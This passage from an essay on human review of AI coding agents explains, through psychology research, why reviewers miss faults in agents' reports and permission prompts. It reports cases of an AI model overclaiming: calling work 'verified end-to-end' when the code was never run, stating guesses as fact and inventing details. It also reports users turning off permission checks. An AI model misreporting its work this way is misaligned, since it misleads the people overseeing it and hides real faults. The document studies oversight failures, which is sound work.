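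*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 people, all experienced with AI text, could tell it from human writing in nine languages. Their average accuracy was 87.6%, but it fell to chance (about 50%) for tweets in Arabic dialects and for Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. Only one person judged each of those sets, so individual ability may have played a part. Still, experience can't help much when a text contains few recognisable signs of its author. That may be true of tweets because they are short, and of Wikipedia articles because models have seen so many of them in training.

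Recognising who wrote a text is also a different task from finding errors in it. Signs of authorship tend to appear throughout an article, so a reader can miss most of them and still be right. But an error may be one wrong number in an otherwise accurate report, and the sentence around it can read the same as if the number were correct. A reader could identify the author of all 300 articles used by Russell and colleagues without checking any facts. Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy, because it did not seem to be an important clue for their readers.

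## How an adapted reader corrects a report's mistakes without noticing them

Many people who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" will say that the daughter received the candle, although the sentence literally says that the candle received the daughter. They have added a missing "to" because the literal meaning is implausible. Ordinary reading depends on small repairs like this, but they are risky for a reviewer. A sentence in a report may sound odd because the work went wrong, and a reviewer who repairs the sentence loses that clue.

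Psychologists call this process noisy-channel inference. Writers make slips and readers misread, so the words that arrive may not be the words that best express what the writer meant. The reader therefore works backwards from the words, w, to a meaning, m:

P(m | w) ∝ P(m) · P(w | m)

P(m) is how plausible the reader found meaning m before seeing the sentence. P(w | m) is how likely a writer who meant m would be to produce the words w. The reader multiplies the two for each possible meaning and scales the results to add up to 1, which gives P(m | w), the probability of each meaning given the words. The theory is that readers behave roughly as if they did this calculation, though nobody does it consciously.

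Suppose the engineer asks an agent to rewrite an old program that converts customer records to another file format, and to keep the output exactly the same. The agent reports, "Converted file is byte-identical to the original." Literally, this means the converted file is the same as the input file, so the new program converts nothing. But the agent may have meant that the file is identical to the old program's output, which is what the engineer wanted.

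The numbers here are invented. The engineer gives the literal meaning a prior probability of 0.02, because few converters fail so completely, and the other meaning 0.98. An agent whose program had converted nothing would use these words 95% of the time. The result then depends on how often the engineer thinks a successful agent would word things this loosely:

| Loose wording after a success | Literal meaning | Plausible meaning | Probability of the literal meaning |
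|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 | 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098 | 0.66 |
| 10% of the time | 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 | 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.098 | 0.16 |

In week one, the engineer expects careful wording, takes the sentence literally and asks what happened. By week ten, the engineer has learned that this agent often leaves words out, and reads the same sentence as good news. The reading changes once the engineer's estimate of how often the agent words things loosely passes about 2%, so a little learning is enough to change it.

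If the agent really is that loose, the correction is usually right. In 1,000 such tasks, 20 programs would convert nothing. The sentence would appear in 19 of the reports on those programs and in 98 reports on programs that work. An engineer who always assumes the plausible meaning would be right 98 times and overlook 19 broken programs. But if the agent is careful and the engineer has misjudged it, the sentence would appear in only about 10 reports on working programs and the same 19 on broken ones. The correction would then hide a real fault about two times in three.

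Comparing two files takes one command, so even a probability of 0.16 is a good reason to check. An engineer who had consciously weighed the two meanings would probably run the command. The greater danger is that the engineer never realises there are two possible meanings.

Growing trust can have the same effect. If the engineer still expects careful wording (1%) but now thinks that only 0.2% of converters fail this way, the literal meaning again has a probability of 0.16. So we can't tell from a missed fault whether the reader had got used to the agent's wording or had come to trust its work.

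### Giving the speaker the benefit of the doubt

In *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013) tested the theory by asking people what sentences like the one about the candle meant. People were more willing to abandon the literal meaning if a small change to the wording would give a plausible one. They also abandoned it more often when they thought the communication contained more errors, which corresponds to a higher P(w | m) for the plausible meaning. They read more literally when strange meanings were more common.

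A foreign accent can also make people expect errors. Gibson, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*, had two men record implausible sentences both with a strong foreign accent and without one. Listeners then answered questions such as "Did the daughter receive something/someone?" The first three experiments, with 840 listeners in the analysis, gave these shares of literal readings:

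| Sentence | First speaker: Israeli accent / no accent | Second speaker: Hindi accent / no accent |
|---|---|---|
| The mother gave the candle the daughter | 30% / 53% | 43% / 62% |
| The mother gave the daughter to the candle | 53% / 76% | 67% / 79% |
| The businessman benefited the tax law | 57% / 69% | 62% / 81% |
| The tax law benefited from the businessman | 71% / 83% | 78% / 92% |
| The ball kicked the girl | 91% / 93% | 96% / 96% |
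| The girl was kicked by the ball | 90% / 94% | 95% / 95% |

Each row shows an example of one sentence type. The accent had a clear effect on the first four types and no reliable effect on the last two. Adding or removing one word makes any of the first four plausible, but "The ball kicked the girl" needs two extra words to become "The ball was kicked by the girl". If readers treat a model's way of writing like an accent, they should overlook a dropped word much more readily than a badly garbled claim.

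Mishearing can't explain much of this, because when another 480 people typed out what they heard, their error rates were below 6% for every type of sentence. Three repeat experiments produced the same pattern, though some of the differences were smaller. FORRT's page on *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*, part of an online atlas of replications, also lists a successful 2026 replication that extended the effect to speakers with language disorders.

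But the listeners had been told to answer "according to what you think the speaker intended", which encourages charitable interpretation. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* describes a continuing dispute about whether people in such experiments misunderstand the sentence, or understand it correctly and change the meaning only when they answer. The engineer is more likely to catch the mistake in the second case, because the literal meaning is still available and a colleague's question ("did the file change at all?") might bring it to mind.

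### Learning which slips to expect

The accent experiments relied on listeners' existing expectations about foreign speakers. In *Comprehenders Model the Nature of Noise in the Environment*, Ryskin, Futrell and colleagues tested whether readers can learn a particular source's mistakes. Participants read 95 sentences presented as transcripts of someone's speech and retyped each one, editing it if they thought the speaker had intended something else. Some participants saw 20 sentences with a word missing ("in the nick time"). Others saw sentences with extra words, swapped words, a mixture of errors or no errors.

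All participants also saw ambiguous test sentences, such as "The oven cleaned the grandmother". A reader can repair this sentence by swapping words ("The grandmother cleaned the oven") or adding them ("The oven was cleaned by the grandmother"). In the larger experiment, with 880 participants, the odds of adding words were nearly four times as high for people who had seen sentences with missing words as for people who had seen the mixture. Seeing swapped words roughly doubled the odds of a swap. People who had seen *extra* words also became more likely to add words, although the theory predicts that they would remove them.

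So 20 sentences were enough to change how readers corrected a new one, and the engineer may have read 200 reports. However, the sentences in this experiment contained obvious errors, and much of a model's unusual phrasing isn't wrong. A newcomer may dismiss "verified red" as sloppy, while a regular reader knows it is a precise claim about a failing test, so adaptation can also make reading *more* literal. If the engineer had learned that the agent leaves out important words only 0.1% of the time, the literal meaning of the sentence about the converted file would have a probability of 0.95.

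Noisy-channel inference also works differently for overclaims. The literal meaning of "tested end to end" is already plausible, so the reader has no reason to reinterpret it. Learning that the agent uses words loosely should make a reader more careful about such claims. A reader who knew that an agent claims complete reviews whether or not it has done them would ignore those claims and check the agent's log. But the reader can learn this only by discovering that some of the claims were false, and reviewers often don't.

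### Reading every word and still missing the error

Readers can miss an error without hesitating. Staub, Dodge and Cohen (2018), in *Failure to detect function word repetitions and omissions in reading*, tracked people's eyes as they read sentences like "Amanda jumped off the the swing and landed on her feet". When asked afterwards whether anything was wrong, readers reported the repeated "the" only 46% of the time. Even when they had looked directly at both copies, they reported it only 66% of the time.

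*Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?* (Huang and Staub, 2021) reviews this and similar experiments. Readers noticed a missing "the" 67% of the time, two swapped words about 86% of the time and a repeated noun about 90% of the time. When they missed a repeated "the", their eyes moved just as they would over a correct sentence. They also didn't rush, so skimming doesn't explain these misses, although slower readers were somewhat better at noticing swapped words.

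This is a problem for the simplest version of noisy-channel theory, in which the reader perceives the error and then corrects it, which should cause at least a brief pause. Huang and Staub suggest that a reader sometimes holds two or more words in mind before fitting them into the sentence, and settles on the sensible arrangement before any difficulty arises. If reviewers do the same with a badly worded claim, they won't remember having doubted it, so asking them whether anything seemed odd would reveal little.

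These experiments did not vary how familiar readers were with a writer, and one comparison counts against a simple link between exposure and misses. Seventeen children aged seven or eight, who read slowly and skipped few words, reported an error in 18% of the sentences with a repeated "the" and in 17% of the correct ones. They could barely tell the two apart (d′ was close to 0), while adults, who had far more reading experience, did much better. Children differ from adults in many other ways, but years of exposure to written English clearly don't leave people worse than beginners at spotting this error.

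### Wrong words that fit

A reviewer can also accept a wrong word because it is close in meaning to the right one. When asked how many of each animal Moses took aboard the Ark, people usually say two, although the Bible story is about Noah. Erickson and Mattson described this Moses illusion in 1981, and *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls it a very robust effect, apparently driven by how closely the two names are related in meaning. The illusion disappears when the name is unrelated, such as Nixon, but people who know the correct answer have still missed related names about half the time.

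An agent might similarly report that it backed up the staging database (the copy used for testing) before changing the production database (the one customers use). An engineer who knows that the production database needed the backup could still miss the mistake, because a staging database fits the context.

Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, found that people were less prone to the illusion in their own field. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people caught more distorted questions when such questions were more common. If the same is true of reports, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as a model improves and its errors become rarer, whether or not they have got used to its way of writing. The illusion is good evidence that informed readers miss errors, but it doesn't show that familiarity with a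 writer makes them miss more, because it also occurs when people read a question for the first time.

### Proofreading familiar text

Proofreading experiments come closer to testing familiarity, and many of their results go against the idea that it makes readers miss more errors. People do find fewer errors in an essay they finished writing 20 minutes earlier than in a stranger's essay. But they find *more* errors in a stranger's essay if they have already read a clean copy of it. A follow-up with a two-week gap suggested that people miss errors in their own writing because they are extremely familiar with it, and that having written it makes no special difference.

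People aren't even consistently worse at finding errors in their own writing. When a computer program planted wrong function words (small words such as "of" and "the") in people's own essays and in other people's, the results favoured the idea that such errors stand out more in a familiar text. In *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?*, 36 people searched for a target letter in an essay of their own and in a stranger's, and missed it less often in their own. Finding a letter is easier than finding a mistake, but it still requires attention to the words on the page.

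In *Fluent Rereading*, Levy, Di Persio and Hollingshead had people read the same text four or five times and cross out misspellings, which were different each time. Over six experiments, readers became faster and caught as many misspellings or more. In *Proofreading familiar text*, people also found errors faster and more accurately in passages they knew. So the engineer isn't necessarily checking less well when their reading time falls from ten minutes to one.

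These results apply only partly to the engineer. A reader who knows a passage can compare it with a memory of the correct version, but the engineer knows only the agent's style and has never seen this particular report. Someone who has learned a style can predict many of its words, and proofreaders tend to miss more errors in words they can easily predict. This gives the worry only limited support, because most of the research is about spelling and may not apply to factual errors, such as a wrong number of passing tests.

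### Testing the idea on AI reports

Applying noisy-channel inference to AI reports is an extrapolation. Wu and Cai (2024), in *Speaker effects in language comprehension*, describe how people build a model of an individual speaker as they get to know them, but leave AI speakers to future research. Readers may think of an agent as a machine that means exactly what it writes, rather than treating it like a foreign speaker who knows more than the words convey.

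An experiment could give two groups 50 reports each on the same work, with the same number of faults and the same feedback on what turned out to be true. One group would get loosely worded reports and the other precise ones. Both groups would then review the same new reports. Some would contain a sentence that discloses a real fault but would read as harmless with a small change, like the one about the converted file. Others would describe sound work in equally odd wording, so that the researchers could calculate both d′ and c.

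If readers learn to correct faults away through noisy-channel inference, the group used to loose wording should miss more of the disclosed faults, mainly in sentences where one small correction turns bad news into good. If that group caught just as many, that would be strong evidence against the idea. If it missed more faults of every kind, including wrong numbers in plain sentences, lower trust thresholds or tiredness would be a better explanation.

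## When familiar and confident wording is taken as evidence

A reviewer can understand a report correctly and still believe too much of it. For example, an agent may write "root cause found" when it has only guessed, and the engineer has to judge whether the claim is true. The wording could affect that judgement in two ways. Familiar wording is easy to read, and people may mistake that ease for a sign of truth. They may also treat words such as "verified" as evidence, because those words have usually accompanied careful work in the past.

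### Repeated claims seem truer

People tend to find a statement truer if they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino were among the first to study it, in 1977. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes their method. People rated the validity of true and false statements, such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", which is false. Two and four weeks later they rated more statements, some repeated and some new. They rated the repeated statements as more valid, even when those statements were false.

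*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for signs that weak results had gone unpublished, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a typical repeated statement would score higher than about 64% of new ones. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) found the effect immediately, a day, a week and a month after the first reading, with average ratings of 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021), people saw statements up to 27 times, and more repetitions made the statements seem truer.

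The usual explanation is processing fluency, which is how easy something feels to read or understand. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth because the two often go together in everyday life. A newer explanation, the referential theory, is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, which makes the statement seem more coherent.

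The two explanations lead to different predictions about the engineer. If any kind of ease makes a claim more believable, a reader who is used to a model's way of writing should believe its new claims more readily. If the effect depends on links in memory, only repeating the claim itself should make it more believable.

### Why knowledge doesn't fully protect

In 2015, Fazio and colleagues tested whether knowing the answer protects people from the effect. In one of their experiments, which *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* re-analyses, 39 people judged 176 statements. Half concerned common knowledge ("The Pacific Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth") and half were obscure. Participants had already seen half of the 176 once.

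The researchers compared two models of what people do. In the first, readers search their memory for the answer and rely on familiarity only if they find nothing. In the second, familiarity sometimes decides the matter before they search. K is the probability of knowing the answer, F the probability that familiarity makes the reader say "true", and G the probability of guessing "true". The probability of accepting a *false* statement is then:

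Knowledge first: (1 − K)F + (1 − K)(1 − F)G

Familiarity first: F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

Suppose K is 0.6 and G is 0.5, and that F is 0 for new statements and 0.2 for repeated ones. These numbers are invented, but they show what is at stake for a reviewer:

| | Accepts true statements | Accepts false statements | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New statement | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Repeated, knowledge first | 84% | 24% | 1.70 | 0.14 |
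| Repeated, familiarity first | 84% | 36% | 1.35 | 0.32 |

Repetition makes people slightly more willing to call a statement true, but no worse at telling true from false, if they use their knowledge first. If they rely on familiarity first, they become somewhat worse at telling the two apart, because they accept falsehoods they could have recognised.

Fazio and colleagues' results favoured the familiarity-first model. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, tested both models again in three experiments with 618 people. The familiarity-first model fitted well in all three, while the original knowledge-first model failed in two. But a version of the knowledge-first model that allowed for people knowing more about true statements than false ones was not ruled out, so the evidence that repetition makes people worse at telling true from false is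 tentative.

One result from Schmidt and Heck's third experiment does not fit well with the idea that F measures fluency. In the familiarity-first model, F for repeated statements was 0.26 among people told that three quarters of the statements were true, and 0.08 among those told that only one quarter were. Ease of reading should not depend on this information. For the engineer, this suggests that familiarity and trust may interact, so a familiar-sounding claim may be more persuasive when it comes from an agent with a reputation for being right.

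### What weakens the effect

Repetition has much less effect on how true a statement seems if people judged whether it was true when they first read it. In Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis, the effect was 0.10 for people who had done this, which is compatible with no effect. It was 0.42 for those who had first done an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statements were, and 0.47 for those who had just read or heard them. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (2025) also reports that the effect disappears when people focus on accuracy. Reviewers are supposed to focus on accuracy, so they may be better protected than most participants in these experiments. But the protection seems to fade after about two days, and an engineer who skims a progress message while doing something else may not judge whether it is true at all.

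General warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference. On average, telling people which statements were false reversed the effect of repetition, making repeated falsehoods seem less true than new statements. Feedback after a delay had one of the largest effects, though that estimate rests on only seven results. Reminding engineers that agents sometimes overclaim may therefore achieve little, but correcting a particular claim should stop them believing it. These studies don't show whether corrections also make people more careful about the next claim.

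An agent can state an untested guess in a progress message, repeat it in a code comment, and repeat it again in the final report. By the third time, it may feel like an established fact to the engineer. But this could happen on the engineer's first day with the agent, before they are used to its way of writing.

### Repeating a style

The engineer reads "tested end to end" every week, but about a different program each time, so the claim is new even though the wording is familiar. Illusory truth experiments mostly repeat the claim word for word, as in 350 of the 366 results in Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis. In the other 16, the claim was reworded but kept its meaning, and the effect was at least as large (0.63 against 0.36, a difference that could be due to chance). The effect therefore doesn't require repeated wording, but these experiments don't show whether repeated wording would be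 enough to produce it when the claim is new.

Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete (2024), in *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?*, describe an experiment in which Lev-Ari and Keysar played trivia statements such as "Ants don't sleep" to English speakers. Listeners rated the statements as less true when the speaker had a foreign accent, although they knew the speakers were only reading out what a native speaker had provided. Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari later found that the gap shrank if listeners had first spent some time hearing the same Polish accent. This is the most direct parallel to the worry about reviewers, because people who had got used to a way of speaking more readily believed new claims made in it.

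FORRT lists one attempt to replicate *Exposing Individuals to Foreign Accent Increases their Trust in What Nonnative Speakers Say*, a close, preregistered study by Barlow and colleagues (2024), and records it as failed. Neither the accent nor earlier exposure to it changed how true the statements seemed. The accent did not make the statements harder to understand either, so the study did not fully test the idea that difficulty lowers belief.

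Other researchers have failed to find the original accent effect. Lorenzoni and colleagues had 60 Italians listen to either native speakers or people with strong foreign accents. Repeated statements seemed truer, as usual, but by a similar amount in both groups. This is evidence against a simple link between how easy speech is to understand and how much people believe it. But the foreign speakers came from 16 countries, which made it hard for listeners to get used to any one accent, so the experiment doesn't test what happens once they do.

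Results for written text are also mixed. Early experiments found that people judged statements to be truer when the colours made them easier to read. In two online studies, Aktepe and Heck (2025, *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*) found that people read high-contrast statements faster but did not believe them more. Getting used to a way of writing makes its meaning easier to understand, which may affect whether people believe a text more than contrast does, but nobody appears to have tested this with an AI model's writing.

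Even the original accent result would support only a milder version of the worry, because exposure reduced a penalty that the accent had carried. By analogy, an engineer used to Claudish would believe a claim about as readily as if the agent had written it in plain English. The engineer would lose some doubt that odd wording had caused in week one. Because that doubt had applied to sound and faulty reports alike, losing it should mostly raise c and leave d′ about the same.

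### Long and confident answers

There is better evidence that people respond to how much a model writes and how sure it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct, given its explanation. Across random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, participants who read the models' ordinary explanations gave the right answer the higher probability about 59% to 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

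In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and the confidence they expressed. The longest explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest had nine, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (54% for the longest and 57% for the shortest, on the same measure). The stated level of confidence also mattered. When the researchers selected only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

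Most of these participants knew too little about the questions to check the answers, so they had little besides the wording to judge by, whereas an engineer reviewing code can run it. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are also old now.

A later experiment with 1,364 people, reported in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), points in the same direction. When people saw a model's answer together with its stated confidence, their accuracy rose from 62% to 70%. Their own confidence rose more, from 69% to 85%, so they were more overconfident than before.

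Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied people who were looking for errors, which makes their experiment more relevant to review. They told models to answer either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and paid crowdworkers to mark factual errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample themselves:

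| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' rates are rough, since they checked only 300 answers for factual errors across all the conditions and knew what they were testing. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. Still, the gap is large. Crowdworkers marked about as many factual errors in answers full of technical terms as in simple ones (4.4% and 5.1%), so complex language did not have the same effect. This suggests that a confident tone may be more of a problem than jargon in an agent's report.

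Text that isn't written by AI can also make people too sure of themselves. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims using a model's explanations were overconfident when they were wrong, but those who used retrieved passages instead were even more confident. None of these studies compared people who were used to a model's way of writing with people who were new to it. They show that wording can affect belief within a single session, without ten weeks of growing trust or fading skill.

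### How "verified" becomes evidence

A word is evidence of sound work only if it appears in a larger share of sound reports than of faulty ones. Suppose 10 of every 100 reports are faulty. A careful human colleague writes "verified" on 80% of sound reports and 10% of faulty ones, so the word appears on 72 sound reports and 1 faulty one. When an engineer sees it, the chance of a fault falls from 10% to 1.4%. An agent might write it on 80% of sound reports but also on 70% of faulty ones, or 72 sound reports and 7 faulty ones, which leaves the chance of a fault at 8.9%. An engineer who reads the agent's "verified" like a colleague's would underestimate the risk by a factor of about six. Some agents may be worse, since a claim of a complete review was almost uninformative in the overclaiming experiments.

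Experience with the agent won't necessarily reveal the problem. Of the 79 reports that contain "verified", 72 are sound, so the word seems to be right 91% of the time. To learn that it adds little, the engineer would have to compare these reports with the 21 that lack it, of which 18 (86%) are sound. Few people keep such a tally, and the engineer would also need to hear about every fault. Trust earned by a good record should make all of an agent's reports more believable, whereas trust in the word "verified" should mostly affect reports that contain it. A study could therefore separate the two by deleting the word from some reports and changing nothing else.

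Overclaims of this kind occur in real work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 draws on 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of the model. In 16 of them, the model reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In 41, it stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 3, it invented important details. Claude identified the problems in the transcripts, so the counts are approximate.

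In one case, a user asked a model to rebuild a revenue report, and the model described the result as "verified end-to-end". It had checked the structure and the permissions but had never run the program, which failed as soon as the user tried it. The same message listed the checks and added that the run "should go through". A reader who knew the vocabulary could have seen that none of these checks involved running the program, but a reader who trusts the word "verified" may skip the rest of the sentence.

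Other wording can imply that the model observed something it did not. While looking for security flaws, the model wrote that it was "indeterminate" which of two stored credentials a program would use. This sounds as if it had run the program and seen varying results, but the test session was empty. In another session, the model described a code change as "verified by tonight's run", although the code had changed after that run. During a software release, it reported "no error movement at all" after searching for only one type of error, while 77,000 errors of another type accumulated.

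Users challenged several of these claims. In the software release case, the model acknowledged that this was the third time in one review that the user had caught a real error, and added that "my prose kept compressing away the load-bearing detail". A model's account of its own mistakes may be wrong. The users appear to have been Anthropic staff, who presumably read a lot of Claude's writing, so familiarity evidently doesn't stop people from catching overclaims. But Anthropic chose these examples partly for their severity and clarity, and they can't show how many overclaims users accepted.

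New readers might find the same words impressive or suspicious. A programmer used to careful colleagues after ten years of working with them may take an agent's "verified" at face value in week one, then become more sceptical after a few failures. Someone who finds the agent's writing strange may start out doubtful and relax as it becomes familiar. In Hosking and colleagues' 2023 experiment, crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers, at a time when few people had much experience with chatbots. Ten weeks with an agent could therefore make the engineer more or less likely to believe its overclaims. The direction probably depends on how often the engineer finds out that a "verified" change had never run.

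## Why people check less as a system proves reliable

An engineer whose agent has been right for nine weeks has a reason to read its next report less closely, regardless of how the agent writes. Psychologists studied this decline in checking among pilots and other operators of automated systems long before anyone reviewed a language model's work. They distinguish two kinds of overreliance. Automation complacency is monitoring a system less closely because it has usually been right, and automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than the other available evidence warrants.

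Suppose the agent reports that all tests pass, but the test log shows one failure. A complacent engineer doesn't open the log, while an engineer with automation bias opens it, sees the failure and still believes the report, perhaps assuming the log is out of date. Putting the log next to the report would help the complacent engineer more.

The laboratory study by Dissanayake and colleagues gives a rough idea of how checks on a coding agent fail. Participants failed to resolve a silent defect in 43 cases. In 29 of these, they ran only the required checks or added general ones, such as rerunning the example in the instructions or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five cases, they tested for a different problem. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant, and in the last four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Most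 failures therefore came from checks that turned up no evidence of the defect, rather than from participants overlooking evidence they had. Complacency could explain the weak checks, but some participants may not have known what to test.

### Steady automation and divided attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed either low or high for some people, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

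After about 20 minutes, people using a system with constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than people using one whose reliability kept changing. People may therefore become less watchful when they think they know what to expect from a machine, even if its record isn't excellent. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and the system's reliability made no difference.

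People often do something else while a coding agent works. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees described scrolling through YouTube. An engineer who does nothing else while reading a report is more like the people who only had to monitor, and may stay alert even after a long run of good reports. This is less likely if the engineer reads it between two other jobs, which is more like the situation of the pilot with fuel to manage.

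Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't remove it. Automation bias also affected both groups, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

The people in the flight simulator became less watchful within 20 minutes, and they had no written reports to get used to. So complacency could explain a fall in the engineer's hit rate over ten weeks even if the agent's way of writing had no effect.

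A failure can make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In some of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks, the agent's code failed visibly. Participants resolved a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it appeared in the very next task, but in 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. The 9% figure comes from only six people, and overall, participants resolved silent defects at about the same rate before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). If the pattern is real, one success was enough to make people relax, which is too quick to be explained by a change in how well they understood the agent's writing.

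### When there is less to find

As a system improves, its errors become rarer, and people are worse at finding rare things. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

In some of these misses, people may have noticed the target but answered too quickly. A later experiment suggests this, because people who could correct their last response caught their mistakes. Someone who has clicked "approve" 40 times in a row might likewise click it on the 41st prompt even though they noticed an error.

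Radiologists write up each case, so hasty clicking is a less likely explanation for their misses. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms to the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Half showed cancer, but the researchers spread them over nine months, so cancer was still present in only about 1% of the cases the radiologists read. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half of the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

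The 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in the clinic were detectable. All six laboratory readers found seven of them, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. False alarms were somewhat less common in the clinic (20% against 27%), though that difference could be due to chance. A clinic differs from a laboratory in more than the number of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole gap in missed cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, since radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real.

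Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report one, and their criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. The researchers found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

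Most of these studies compared a target rate of about 50% with one of 2% to 5%. A fall from 10 faulty reports per hundred to 4 would probably have a much smaller effect, because the meta-analysis found smaller shifts when the two rates were closer.

The shift was also larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right. If targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. The engineer gets similar feedback each time they accept a report and the code works. Researchers have found the opposite effect in some classification tasks without feedback, where people start to include doubtful cases in a category as it becomes rarer. As real errors become rarer, a reviewer who seldom learns how the work turned out might therefore flag more harmless oddities.

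One kind of error can be rare even when errors in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a search game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had fewer chances to learn what the rare items looked like, and some of those items may have been harder to see. An engineer who regularly catches missing tests could likewise overlook a made-up measurement the first time an agent reports one.

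If a model's errors become rarer while its readers are getting used to its writing, the rarity alone could produce extra misses.

### Approving commands in Claude Code

Claude Code used to ask users for permission by default before it ran a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people review these requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

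Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the closest evidence in this section to the engineer's situation, because the testers were approving an agent's actions and caught fewer dangerous ones as they went on.

However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% describe different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the swap at random. If it didn't, testers who saw many prompts may have differed from the others from the start. For example, someone who approves everything within a second gets through more prompts in an hour and might have missed the dangerous command at any point.

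Anthropic also doesn't report the testers' false-alarm rate, meaning how often they refused harmless commands. If that rate fell from, say, 3% early in a session to about 0.5% after 50 prompts, greater leniency alone could explain the whole decline, without the testers getting worse at telling harmful commands from harmless ones.

The testers were reviewing code that wasn't theirs and belonged to no real project, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do any damage. The study could therefore underestimate how often programmers catch a dangerous command in their own work. It could also overestimate this, because people who know that someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual, and real mistakes are often less obvious than the commands in the study. Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that people review commands badly, because when it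 published the results it was about to replace most permission prompts with the automated check that the experiment compared with people.

Data from ordinary use also suggest that many approvals are automatic. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they haven't stopped questioning the agent altogether. However, users have more reasons to disagree with a plan than with a single command. They may reject a sound plan because they would rather do something else first, whereas most commands are routine steps in work they have already requested. The 97% would be alarming only if many of the approved commands should have been refused, and we can't determine that from the approval rate alone.

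Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

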